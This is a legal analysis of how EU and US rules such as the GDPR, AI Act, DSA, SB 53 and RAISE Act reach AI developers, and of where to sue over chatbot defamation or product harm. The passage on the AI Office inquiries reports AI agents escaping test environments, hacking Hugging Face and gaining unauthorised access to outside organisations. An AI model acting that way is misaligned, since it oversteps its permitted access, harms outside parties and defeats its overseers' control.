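A competition authority can also consider privacy. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from different services without consent. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if that is necessary to establish an abuse of a dominant position. The competition authority must consult the data protection authorities and may not contradict their decisions on the same conduct. The German case did not end until 2024, so this route can take as long as waiting for the lead authority.

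### Whether these routes undermine the one-stop-shop

Companies can object that these routes defeat the purpose of having one regulator. Meta discussed its training plans with the DPC for more than a year but still faced a challenge from a consumer organisation in Cologne and an urgent procedure in Hamburg. Because a developer usually runs one model for everyone, a ban that protects the residents of one country can also force the developer to change the product elsewhere. The strictest forum could then set the rule for all of Europe.

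The GDPR itself provides most of the ways to act without the lead authority. It gives people a right to sue in addition to their right to complain to an authority, and it makes exceptions to the lead authority system for local and urgent cases. In a 2021 case between Facebook and Belgium's data protection authority, the Court of Justice ruled that a non-lead authority can take a company to court over cross-border processing only where the GDPR gives it the power to act and it follows the rules on cooperation.

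This reply is convincing as applied to courts. The one-stop-shop determines which authority supervises a company, but it does not guarantee that no one else will judge the company's conduct. Without Article 79(2), the Dutch resident's rights would depend on how quickly the DPC acted. The reply is weaker for consumer and competition authorities, whose powers come from other laws. But a developer cannot expect a data protection rule to exempt it from those laws, and the duty to consult reduces the risk of contradictory decisions.

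Courts could still reach different conclusions from the lead authority about the same conduct, though this did not happen in either of the main cases. The Cologne court reached the same result as the DPC, and the DPC had opened an investigation into Grok but not decided it when the Amsterdam court ruled. The Court of Justice could settle a conflict, but the Cologne court could not refer its question there in urgent proceedings, so the fastest routes are the least likely to produce an answer that applies across the EU.

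## Rules that apply wherever the company is based

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company can influence which authority takes the lead in supervising it by choosing where in the EU it makes its decisions. Newer AI laws leave less room for this because they mostly apply to anyone who serves the market, so a developer can usually avoid them only by keeping its product out.

### Placing a model on the EU market

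The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, and for the general-purpose models behind them. Under Article 2, it covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business counts, even if the model is free. The Act also covers a foreign provider of an AI system if people use the system's output in the EU. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes the Act as applying globally.

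One of the AI Act's main exclusions, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Another covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

The Act partly makes up for the territorial limits of copyright law, which weakened Getty's case against Stability AI. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and recital 106 extends this to providers that trained their models elsewhere. The example company would need such a policy even though it trained its model in Texas. But only a regulator can enforce this duty, so it would not give the German novelist a claim for damages.

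Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. It must resign and inform the regulator if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

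The example company could appoint its Dublin subsidiary, but this would not put an Irish authority in charge of the model. It also would not make the subsidiary liable for the parent's fines, because the Act imposes fines relating to general-purpose models on the provider.

### One supervisor in Brussels

The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Unlike the GDPR, these rules involve no lead authority, and national authorities cannot force a vote on a draft decision. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

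A group might still try to reduce its fine by naming a small subsidiary as provider, because the fine depends on the provider's turnover. The Commission would probably argue that the whole group is one undertaking, as it does in competition cases, but no court has ruled on this under the AI Act.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI omnibus. It is separate from the broader Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation. The AI omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of two groups of AI systems, with some exceptions for sensitive sectors:

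- systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model;
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

The AI Office therefore supervises the example company's own chatbot. If a Dutch bank builds a customer service assistant on the same model, a Dutch authority supervises the assistant. A national authority that suspects the company's chatbot breaks the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The national authority cannot take over the case.

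For these systems, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover and make a company's promises binding. Its officials may enter business premises only in the EU, but most of the example company's useful records would probably be in San Francisco.

The change matters most for Grok. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. The AI Office supervises Grok on two grounds, because the same group developed both Grok and its underlying model, and because Grok is built into X, a designated platform. Fines for breaking the ban can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million,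 whichever is higher, while the Amsterdam court capped its penalties at €10 million per company.

People can report a suspected breach directly to the AI Office through an online complaint tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The family in Milan could do this without working out which company in the group is responsible. But the AI Office cannot award them compensation, and the Act does not give them the GDPR's right to sue an authority that ignores a complaint.

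### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads them as a sign that the Office expects providers to have already appointed a representative and prepared their documents. Mätzler's firm sells representative services, so it has an interest in providers taking the duty seriously.

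Two incidents from the summer tested the Act's reach. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

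Euronews calls this an investigation in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), but the Commission had not announced formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported that day, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that proceedings could open as early as December.

The companies' best defence is the exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission responds that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market.

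The defence is most convincing for a model that the company never releases in Europe. If the company later sells the model there, it has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and an escape during testing is obvious evidence about those risks. A regulator could then examine the incident without treating the test itself as the violation. The outcome depends on what the company released and when, and moving its head office would not help.

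Soares also writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about another escape, in May 2026. The escape happened before the Commission's power to issue fines began, so it is uncertain whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for the missing report.

### The Digital Services Act's two levels

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry other people's content or help users find it. Like the AI Act, it applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. But it divides supervision by the size of the service.

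The country of the company's main EU establishment supervises an ordinary service. A company with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative, and the representative's country then supervises the service. This gives the company more choice than the GDPR does, since it can choose its regulator by choosing its representative. But the representative can be liable for the company's violations, so a reputable one may be hard to find.

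A service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU moves to the second level once the Commission designates it as a very large online platform or search engine. It then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks it poses to society. Only the Commission can enforce these extra duties, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also enforce the DSA's ordinary duties against the service. The home country can enforce those too, but only if the Commission has not opened a case on the same infringement.

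On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). ChatGPT had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, roughly three and a half times the threshold. The Commission regards it as a hybrid service because it answers questions and searches the internet (Kitson, 2026, *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*). It is the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct DSA supervision, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026).

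OpenAI's Irish company provides ChatGPT in the EU, so Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would otherwise have been the main DSA supervisor. Moving the subsidiary to Lisbon would not have prevented the change of supervisor. OpenAI reported the user count itself (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026), so the figure would be difficult for it to dispute.

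The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with that act's extra duties. The Commission will then be ChatGPT's main supervisor under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. But under the AI omnibus, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

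National regulators supervise competitors with fewer users. If the example company had 10 million EU users, Ireland would supervise its chatbot's search function, and moving to another EU country could still change its regulator.

### California and New York

In the United States, the main laws on advanced models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

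These definitions do not depend on where the company is incorporated, has its head office or trains its models. But California courts presume that the state's laws do not cover conduct entirely outside the state, so some link to California is probably necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices there. For a developer in Texas or China, offering the model to Californians should be enough, although no court has ruled on this.

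New York's RAISE Act expressly applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power, but later amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

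The penalties are much smaller than in Europe. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of that revenue. State attorneys general also sue developers over harm to users under general consumer law.

| Law | What triggers it | Who supervises | Maximum fine | What a company gains by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An EU establishment, or serving or monitoring people in the EU | Lead authority, or every national authority | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Possibly a different lead authority |
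| AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Nothing |
| DSA, ordinary services | Offering the service in the EU | Country of main establishment or representative | 6% of worldwide turnover | A different national regulator |
| DSA, very large services | Designation, at 45 million monthly EU users | Mainly the European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover | Almost nothing |
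| SB 53 | Training a frontier model, with some link to California | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Little while it serves Californians |
| RAISE Act | A frontier model developed, deployed or operating in New York | New York's attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Little while it serves New Yorkers |

### Whether a state can regulate companies elsewhere

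A developer could object that California is in effect regulating work done in Texas. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that individual states may not burden that trade too heavily. Developers can argue that this limit applies especially to AI, because a company usually trains one model for the whole country.

The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to make in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, and nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The producers claimed that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The court rejected that rule. California treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, and the older cases the producers cited had mostly concerned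 states protecting their own businesses or consumers at the expense of other states.

A law that treats all developers alike and applies to models offered in the state should therefore usually survive. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require plans and reports, which burden a company less than rules on how to train a model would. The pork producers made a similar argument, that products are hard to separate by destination, and they lost.

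In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), however, the federal appeals court for the western states struck down part of a California law that required sellers living in California to pay artists a royalty on resales, even if the sale took place in New York. The court held that the seller's residence in California was not a sufficient link. The decision predates the pork case, but it suggests that a state cannot regulate all of a company's dealings elsewhere solely because the company's head office is in that state.

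xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, is weak evidence on this question because it did not depend on the argument about other states. AB 2013 requires anyone who offers generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of the training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, violated its right to free speech and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. A final ruling could still go the other way.

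### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), but as of early December 2026 it had passed no general law overriding state AI rules. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of many state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to limit the state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, including on the ground that they interfere with trade between states. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges, and the pork case makes that harder. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework that would stop states from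 regulating AI development.

The November 2026 elections probably made a broad override less likely. Uuk's newsletter reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A compromise that combines federal safety rules with limits on state laws remains possible. Until Congress passes one or a court blocks the state laws, developers have to comply with SB 53 and, from January, the RAISE Act.

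## Choosing a court for a defamation claim

Regulators can fine the example company, but the Dutch resident whom its chatbot called a criminal may want a public correction, an order against repeating the claim, or money. A defamation suit is the usual way to get these. Courts in several countries might hear it, and they differ in how much of the harm they can address, who has to prove what, and how much a win is worth.

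### Where to sue in the EU

The company's Dublin subsidiary is domiciled in Ireland, so the resident can sue it there for all the harm. Article 7(2) of Brussels I bis also lets a claimant sue where the harm occurred. The Court of Justice has decided in several cases where harm to a reputation occurs.

In *Shevill* (1995), a French newspaper had linked an Englishwoman who had worked briefly in a Paris bureau de change to laundering drug money. The paper sold more than 200,000 copies in France and about 230 in England. The court let her sue in England, but only for the harm done there. To claim for all the harm at once, she had to sue in the publisher's home country.

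A web page can reach readers everywhere, so in *eDate* (2011) the court also let claimants sue in the country where they have their centre of interests. This is normally where they live, though work or other close ties may place it elsewhere. *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017) extended the rule to companies. The court also held that only a court with power over the whole claim can order a correction or removal, since a web page is the same in every country. Under *Gtflix* (2021), a claimant who wants a page removed can still seek damages in another country for the harm done there.

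| Court | Damages it can award | Power to order a correction or removal |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's home country | For all the harm | Yes |
| Claimant's centre of interests | For all the harm | Yes |
| Any other EU country where people could read the statement | For the harm in that country | No |

The Dutch resident can therefore normally bring the whole claim against the Dublin company in the Netherlands. Article 7(2) does not apply to the San Francisco parent, but a Dutch court could also hear a claim against the parent under Article 6 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, which has a rule in nearly the same words.

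### An answer that only one person saw

The Court of Justice developed these rules for newspapers and web pages. A chatbot usually shows its answer to one person and may give the next person a different one.

The case for suing at the centre of interests is weaker when a chatbot's answer reaches only one user. In *eDate*, the court relied on the fact that anyone could open the page, which made it hard to count its readers. That difficulty doesn't arise if only one user, in Brussels, saw the answer, and the harm may have happened in Belgium. The company could argue that the resident should sue there or in Ireland. The resident could reply that the same model may well repeat the claim to people in the Netherlands. That argument supports an injunction better than damages, because Article 7(2) also covers places where harm "may occur".

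The company could also argue that it could not have known whom its chatbot would name. In *Mittelbayerischer Verlag* (2021), a Polish Holocaust survivor sued a German newspaper in Warsaw for calling Treblinka a Polish extermination camp. The Court of Justice held that a person cannot sue at their centre of interests if the text does not identify them individually, because the publisher could not have foreseen a suit there. The chatbot's answer named the resident, which should satisfy this test as written. But a newspaper knows what it prints, and no court appears to have decided whether the same reasoning applies to text that nobody at the company read.

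Private answers also make it hard for a resident to prove who received the claim, since any logs are held by the company. Campact, a German campaign organisation, discovered a false statement by Grok because the exchange was public on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned of a false statement about him only when a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with Google's AI summary and cancelled his concert, as CKOM reports. If only the resident has seen the answer, there is probably no defamation claim, since a statement harms a reputation only when it reaches someone else.

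A court cannot order the company to take down a chatbot answer as it would a web page, so it has to forbid the company to repeat the claim. LG München I, a Munich court, did this in *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two local publishers to subscription scams. The court banned specific claims as they appeared in two screenshots. Google pointed out that its summaries had since changed, but the court thought the algorithm could produce the old claims again, and Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached.

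### Which country's law applies

Rome II leaves the choice of law in defamation cases to national rules. In the Munich case the publishers could choose German law, because German rules let a victim ask for the law of the place where the harm took effect. Dutch rules apply Rome II by analogy to wrongs it excludes, so a Dutch court would normally apply Dutch law.

The outcome is harder to predict in Dublin. Under judge-made rules, Irish courts apply the law of the country most closely connected with the wrong, which could easily be the Netherlands. The resident might sue in Ireland for its larger awards and find the judge applying Dutch law. In England, a claimant suing over defamation committed abroad usually still has to show that the statement was wrongful both there and in the country where people read it.

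### England and Australia

English law favours claimants because the defendant has to prove that a defamatory statement is true. Foreigners with weak links to England used to sue there for this reason, until Parliament passed section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013. Under that section, a court can hear a claim against someone domiciled outside the United Kingdom only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate of the places where the statement was published. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a statement published 100,000 times in Australia and 5,000 times in England, for which Australia would probably be the better forum.

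A claimant might satisfy section 9 more easily over a chatbot's answer than over a newspaper article published worldwide, because if the only person who saw the answer was in London, England is the only place of publication. But section 1 also requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation, which is difficult to show when the only reader did not know the claimant. England is therefore a realistic choice mainly for people with a reputation there, or against a developer domiciled there.

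Australia is more open to claims against foreign publishers. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), the Melbourne businessman Joseph Gutnick sued Dow Jones, the American publisher of *Barron's*, over an online article. Dow Jones argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where its servers were. Australia's High Court held that defamation happens where a reader downloads and understands the text, so Gutnick could sue in Victoria under Victorian law. He had limited his claim to harm in Victoria.

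On that reasoning, someone in Melbourne who reads a chatbot's answer receives it in Victoria, wherever the developer runs the model. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as a convicted participant in a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped to expose. He did not sue, so the Australian courts never considered the point.

### American courts

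An American court outside a company's home states can hear a claim against the company only if the claim is tied to its dealings with the court's state. The Supreme Court applied this limit to defamation in two 1984 cases.

In *Calder v. Jones*, the entertainer Shirley Jones sued a reporter and an editor from Florida over an article in the *National Enquirer*. The court let California hear the case because the article concerned her life and work there, relied on Californian sources and did most of its harm there. In *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine*, a New Yorker sued an Ohio company in New Hampshire, where the magazine sold 10,000 to 15,000 copies a month. She chose New Hampshire because the deadline for suing had passed everywhere else. The court allowed this and let her claim for harm across the country.

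*Walden v. Fiore* (2014) later held that a claimant's own ties to a state are not enough for jurisdiction there, because the defendant must have created the connection. A developer whose chatbot only answered a question about a Texan could cite this to contest a suit in Texas, while the Texan could point to the developer's many subscribers there.

None of this should matter much to the Dutch resident, who has no home state in the US and would do best to sue in California or Delaware, where the company is at home. The company might still ask the court to send the case to the Netherlands.

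The bigger obstacle is the law on fault. The US Constitution strongly protects speech about public matters, so a claimant usually has to prove that the statement is false. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A private person must show at least negligence, and to recover damages must often also prove either actual loss or actual malice. These tests depend on what a publisher knew or should have known about a statement, and a developer normally knows nothing about a particular answer until someone complains.

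Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may give developers another defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A developer could argue that the chatbot's words come from its training data, the web pages it searched or the user's prompt. That argument is unconvincing when the chatbot invents a conviction that appears in none of them, and the two legislators who wrote Section 230 have said it does not protect generative AI. But the question remains unsettled, and OpenAI did not rely on the law in its best-known defamation case.

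### How the AI cases have gone

| Case | Court | Dispute over the forum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia state court | Not what decided the case | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | Federal court, Maryland | Microsoft relied on its terms of use | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota state court | Google tried to move it to federal court, too late | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
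| Starbuck v. Meta | Delaware state court | None reported | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Delaware state court | None reported | Google's request for dismissal refused, July 2026 |
| Campact v. xAI | Hamburg Regional Court | Court relied on the post's links to Germany | Interim ban, September 2025 |
| Two publishers v. Google | Munich Regional Court I | Court relied on the publishers' seat in Munich | Interim ban, May 2026 |
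| MacIsaac v. Google | Ontario Superior Court | Not decided | Withdrawn, July 2026 |

No American court had awarded damages in these cases by early December 2026. In *Walters*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The journalist quickly found that this was false and did not publish it. The judge held that, given OpenAI's warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The judge also found no proof of fault, and Walters conceded that he had lost nothing.

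The ruling in *Walters v OpenAI* gives developers little protection when users do believe the chatbot. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) argues that the ruling's assumption about reasonable readers will be harder to defend as people use AI in everyday and professional decisions. An English court might reach the same result for different reasons.

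Wolf River Electric, a solar panel company, has a much better case on harm. Google's AI Overviews falsely said that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River claims that customers cancelled contracts as a result, including one worth $150,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company has evidence of losses and appears not to be a public figure.

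Google and Wolf River first disputed which court would hear the case. Large companies often prefer federal courts because they expect them to favour local claimants less and dismiss cases more readily. Google could have moved the case to federal court because the parties came from different states and more than $75,000 was at stake, but it had 30 days to do so. Wolf River had sent a letter with its complaint on 14 March 2025 claiming losses of $24.7 million. Google applied on 9 June, after Wolf River had raised its estimate to between $110 million and $210 million. The federal judge held that the 30 days had started with the March letter and sent the case back to Ramsey County.

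Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta and Google in Delaware, where the companies are chartered. This avoided any argument about whether the court had jurisdiction over them. Meta's chatbot had said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He dropped the case against Meta in a settlement under which he agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. He alleges that Google's chatbot accused him of child rape and other crimes.

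On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the Google case, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. Starbuck is trying to prove actual malice partly with the chatbot's statements that Google had built bias against him into the model. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this "sensational" theory. The chatbot's statements about its own design are poor evidence, because Starbuck's complaint is that the chatbot makes things up. The judge held only that it was too early to rule the theory out, because Google had not yet disclosed any documents.

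Delaware has also become a common place to file politically charged defamation suits. French President Emmanuel Macron is suing the podcaster Candace Owens in Delaware, so a European claimant can at least start a case there.

The German claimants did better and got their orders faster. Grok posted on 6 August 2025 that a large share of Campact's money came from the federal government. LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025) banned the statement seven weeks later without a hearing. The court accepted jurisdiction over xAI because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells points out that the court did not rely on Grok simply being available in Germany. A private answer in English about the Dutch resident would have fewer such links to one country.

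Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but xAI offered no evidence. Grok's description of its own statements as based on facts also mattered. The court held xAI responsible because xAI had adopted the post by displaying it on its account. That reasoning is easier to apply to a public account than to a private chat.

The Munich court went further and treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement, because the summary used new words, had its own structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts had previously required search engines to act only after notice of an obvious violation. The judges saw no reason to extend this limit to AI Overviews, because people can use the internet without them and Google can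 check its summaries against their sources. They added that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no linked website had made the claim.

The judges did not decide whether a provider is liable only after a warning. The answer would not have changed the outcome here, because the publishers had written to Google on 2 February 2026 and then used its online form, and a search on 10 February still produced a similar summary.

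As in Hamburg, the defendant had to prove the more damaging factual claims. The publishers lost on a milder claim, that they worked with a particular debt collector, because it was not harmful enough to shift the burden of proof to the defendant and they had offered no evidence against it. The judges also gave Google's freedom of speech less weight because an algorithm had written the text.

Google asked the court to limit the ban to Germany, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The court refused, partly because other EU countries must recognise its judgments. *Bolagsupplysningen* would have been a better reason, since it lets a court at the claimant's centre of interests order removal outright. According to Security Management, Google said it would appeal. Both German orders are interim. German courts do not always favour claimants. In September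 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a claim by plastic surgeons because the AI Overview was not false when read as a whole, though it accepted that Google could be liable in principle.

The Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for 1.5 million Canadian dollars because its AI Overview had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He withdrew the suit on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). The withdrawal does not show whether the claim had merit or whether Google paid him anything. Google could have disputed jurisdiction, since MacIsaac's cancelled concert was to be in Nova Scotia. In *Haaretz.com v. Goldhar* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court stopped a Toronto businessman's Ontario suit against an Israeli newspaper because Israel was clearly the more appropriate forum.

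As of May 2026, Irish courts had not settled how to divide liability between AI providers and users, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Law inadequate to AI challenges, DSBA webinar hears*. This is a disadvantage of suing the Dublin company in Ireland, because the resident might have to pay for a test case.

Defamation claims over AI are also spreading from text to images. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, describes a class action against xAI in California in which the plaintiffs argue that Grok's sexualised images are defamatory because they suggest that the women shown really posed for them.

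### Complaining about inaccurate personal data

Under the GDPR, a person can act without proving harm to their reputation. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. The controller has to show that it complies. A person can complain to a data protection authority for free, even if nobody else has seen the false answer. The Munich publishers couldn't use this route because the GDPR protects only human beings.

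NOYB made the first such complaint against OpenAI in Austria in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block certain answers only by also filtering out other information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's DPC, which received it in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025.

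NOYB tried to avoid the same result in the case of the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had called a murderer. It directed the March 2025 complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish subsidiary did not make the relevant decisions about the product. The Norwegian authority might have kept the case if it had agreed, but the complaint still ended up with the DPC.

On the merits, developers can argue that they warn users about mistakes and that a model doesn't store facts in a form anyone can edit. In May 2024, the EDPB's ChatGPT task force considered such warnings helpful for transparency but not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy. It is less clear what a correction would involve. By the time of the Norwegian complaint, ChatGPT searched the web for information about people and no longer repeated the murder story, but NOYB objected that the false data might remain in the model.

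An authority can order a correction or impose a fine, but it does not award the complainant damages. The resident would have to sue for damages, and can bring the GDPR claim in the Netherlands together with the defamation claim.

### What the Dutch resident should choose

| Option | Who has to prove what | What the resident could get | Cost | Likely worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch court | Resident proves the answer appeared; company needs a factual basis for the accusation | Ban, correction, damages | Moderate; the loser usually pays only standard costs | Fast ban, but probably only a few thousand euros |
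| Irish court | Company proves truth, if Irish law applies | Ban, correction, damages | High; the loser usually pays most of both sides' costs | Possibly a large award, but slow and uncertain |
| California or Delaware court | Resident proves falsity and at least negligence, and often loss | Mainly damages | High, unless a lawyer works for a share of the award | Little without large, provable losses |
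| GDPR complaint | Company shows that it complied | Correction or a fine, no damages | Free | Useful, but may take years |

For a private person with no measurable loss, the Dutch court is the best choice. Dutch judges weigh the right to reputation against freedom of expression, and an invented conviction has no factual basis. The resident could ask for an urgent order within weeks, as Offlimits did over Grok, and should name both the Dublin and the San Francisco companies. A judgment for damages would be easier to enforce against the Irish company, because the SPEECH Act restricts the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments in the United States.

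Ireland is more attractive if the false answer did serious damage. In *Higgins v. Irish Aviation Authority* (2022), Ireland's Supreme Court awarded a pilot €202,500 over false emails that reached only a few people, so a small audience does not rule out a large award. But if the judge applied Dutch law, the resident could lose this advantage and still face Irish legal costs.

An American suit makes sense mainly for a claimant like Wolf River, which can show a jury cancelled contracts. If a resident sues in California, state law allows early dismissal of a weak claim over speech on public issues, and the resident must then pay the company's legal fees.

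Before suing, the resident should save dated screenshots, ask anyone else who saw the answer for a copy, and report the answer to the company through every channel it offers. Google argued that it should be liable only after a warning, but this failed because the Munich publishers had sent it two notices. In the United States, a notice would also be the simplest way to show that the company knew about the falsehood if the chatbot repeated it.

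The resident can file a GDPR complaint at the same time, but should not wait for the result, because the complaint does not stop the deadlines for a defamation suit. Those are normally one year in England, Ireland and California and two in Delaware. The Norwegian complaint has already taken longer than a year. Dutch law normally allows five years, though an urgent order becomes harder to get the longer the resident waits.

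## Choosing a court for a product liability claim

The family of the teenager in Milan has a different kind of claim from the Dutch resident's. Product liability law can compensate for the teenager's psychological illness without proof that the company was careless. EU law is about to make these claims easier, and American families have already brought dozens of lawsuits against chatbot developers.

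### What the new EU directive covers

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software however the company supplies it, including over the internet. Its recitals name AI systems and treat the provider of one as its manufacturer. The directive also covers a free chatbot if the company offers it in the course of business.

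The directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are also only information.

The family should therefore base its claim on the chatbot's design, for example that it flattered the user, prolonged conversations and did not check ages. Recital 32 helps, because it makes a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Someone injured by a single wrong answer, such as a mistaken drug dose, would find it harder to distinguish the horseradish case.

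Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use for work. A medically recognised psychological illness counts only if a doctor has certified it and it affects the person's general health, so the Milan doctor's diagnosis is essential. The family can also recover money for pain and suffering if national law allows it. The directive excludes harm that is purely financial or only a breach of privacy, so it would not help the Dutch resident, the German users, or Aerenlund, whose loss was an eviction.

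The new directive originally covered products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which would have left products released on that day under neither directive. In May 2026 the EU corrected the date to 8 December. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, which will at first cover every existing chatbot.

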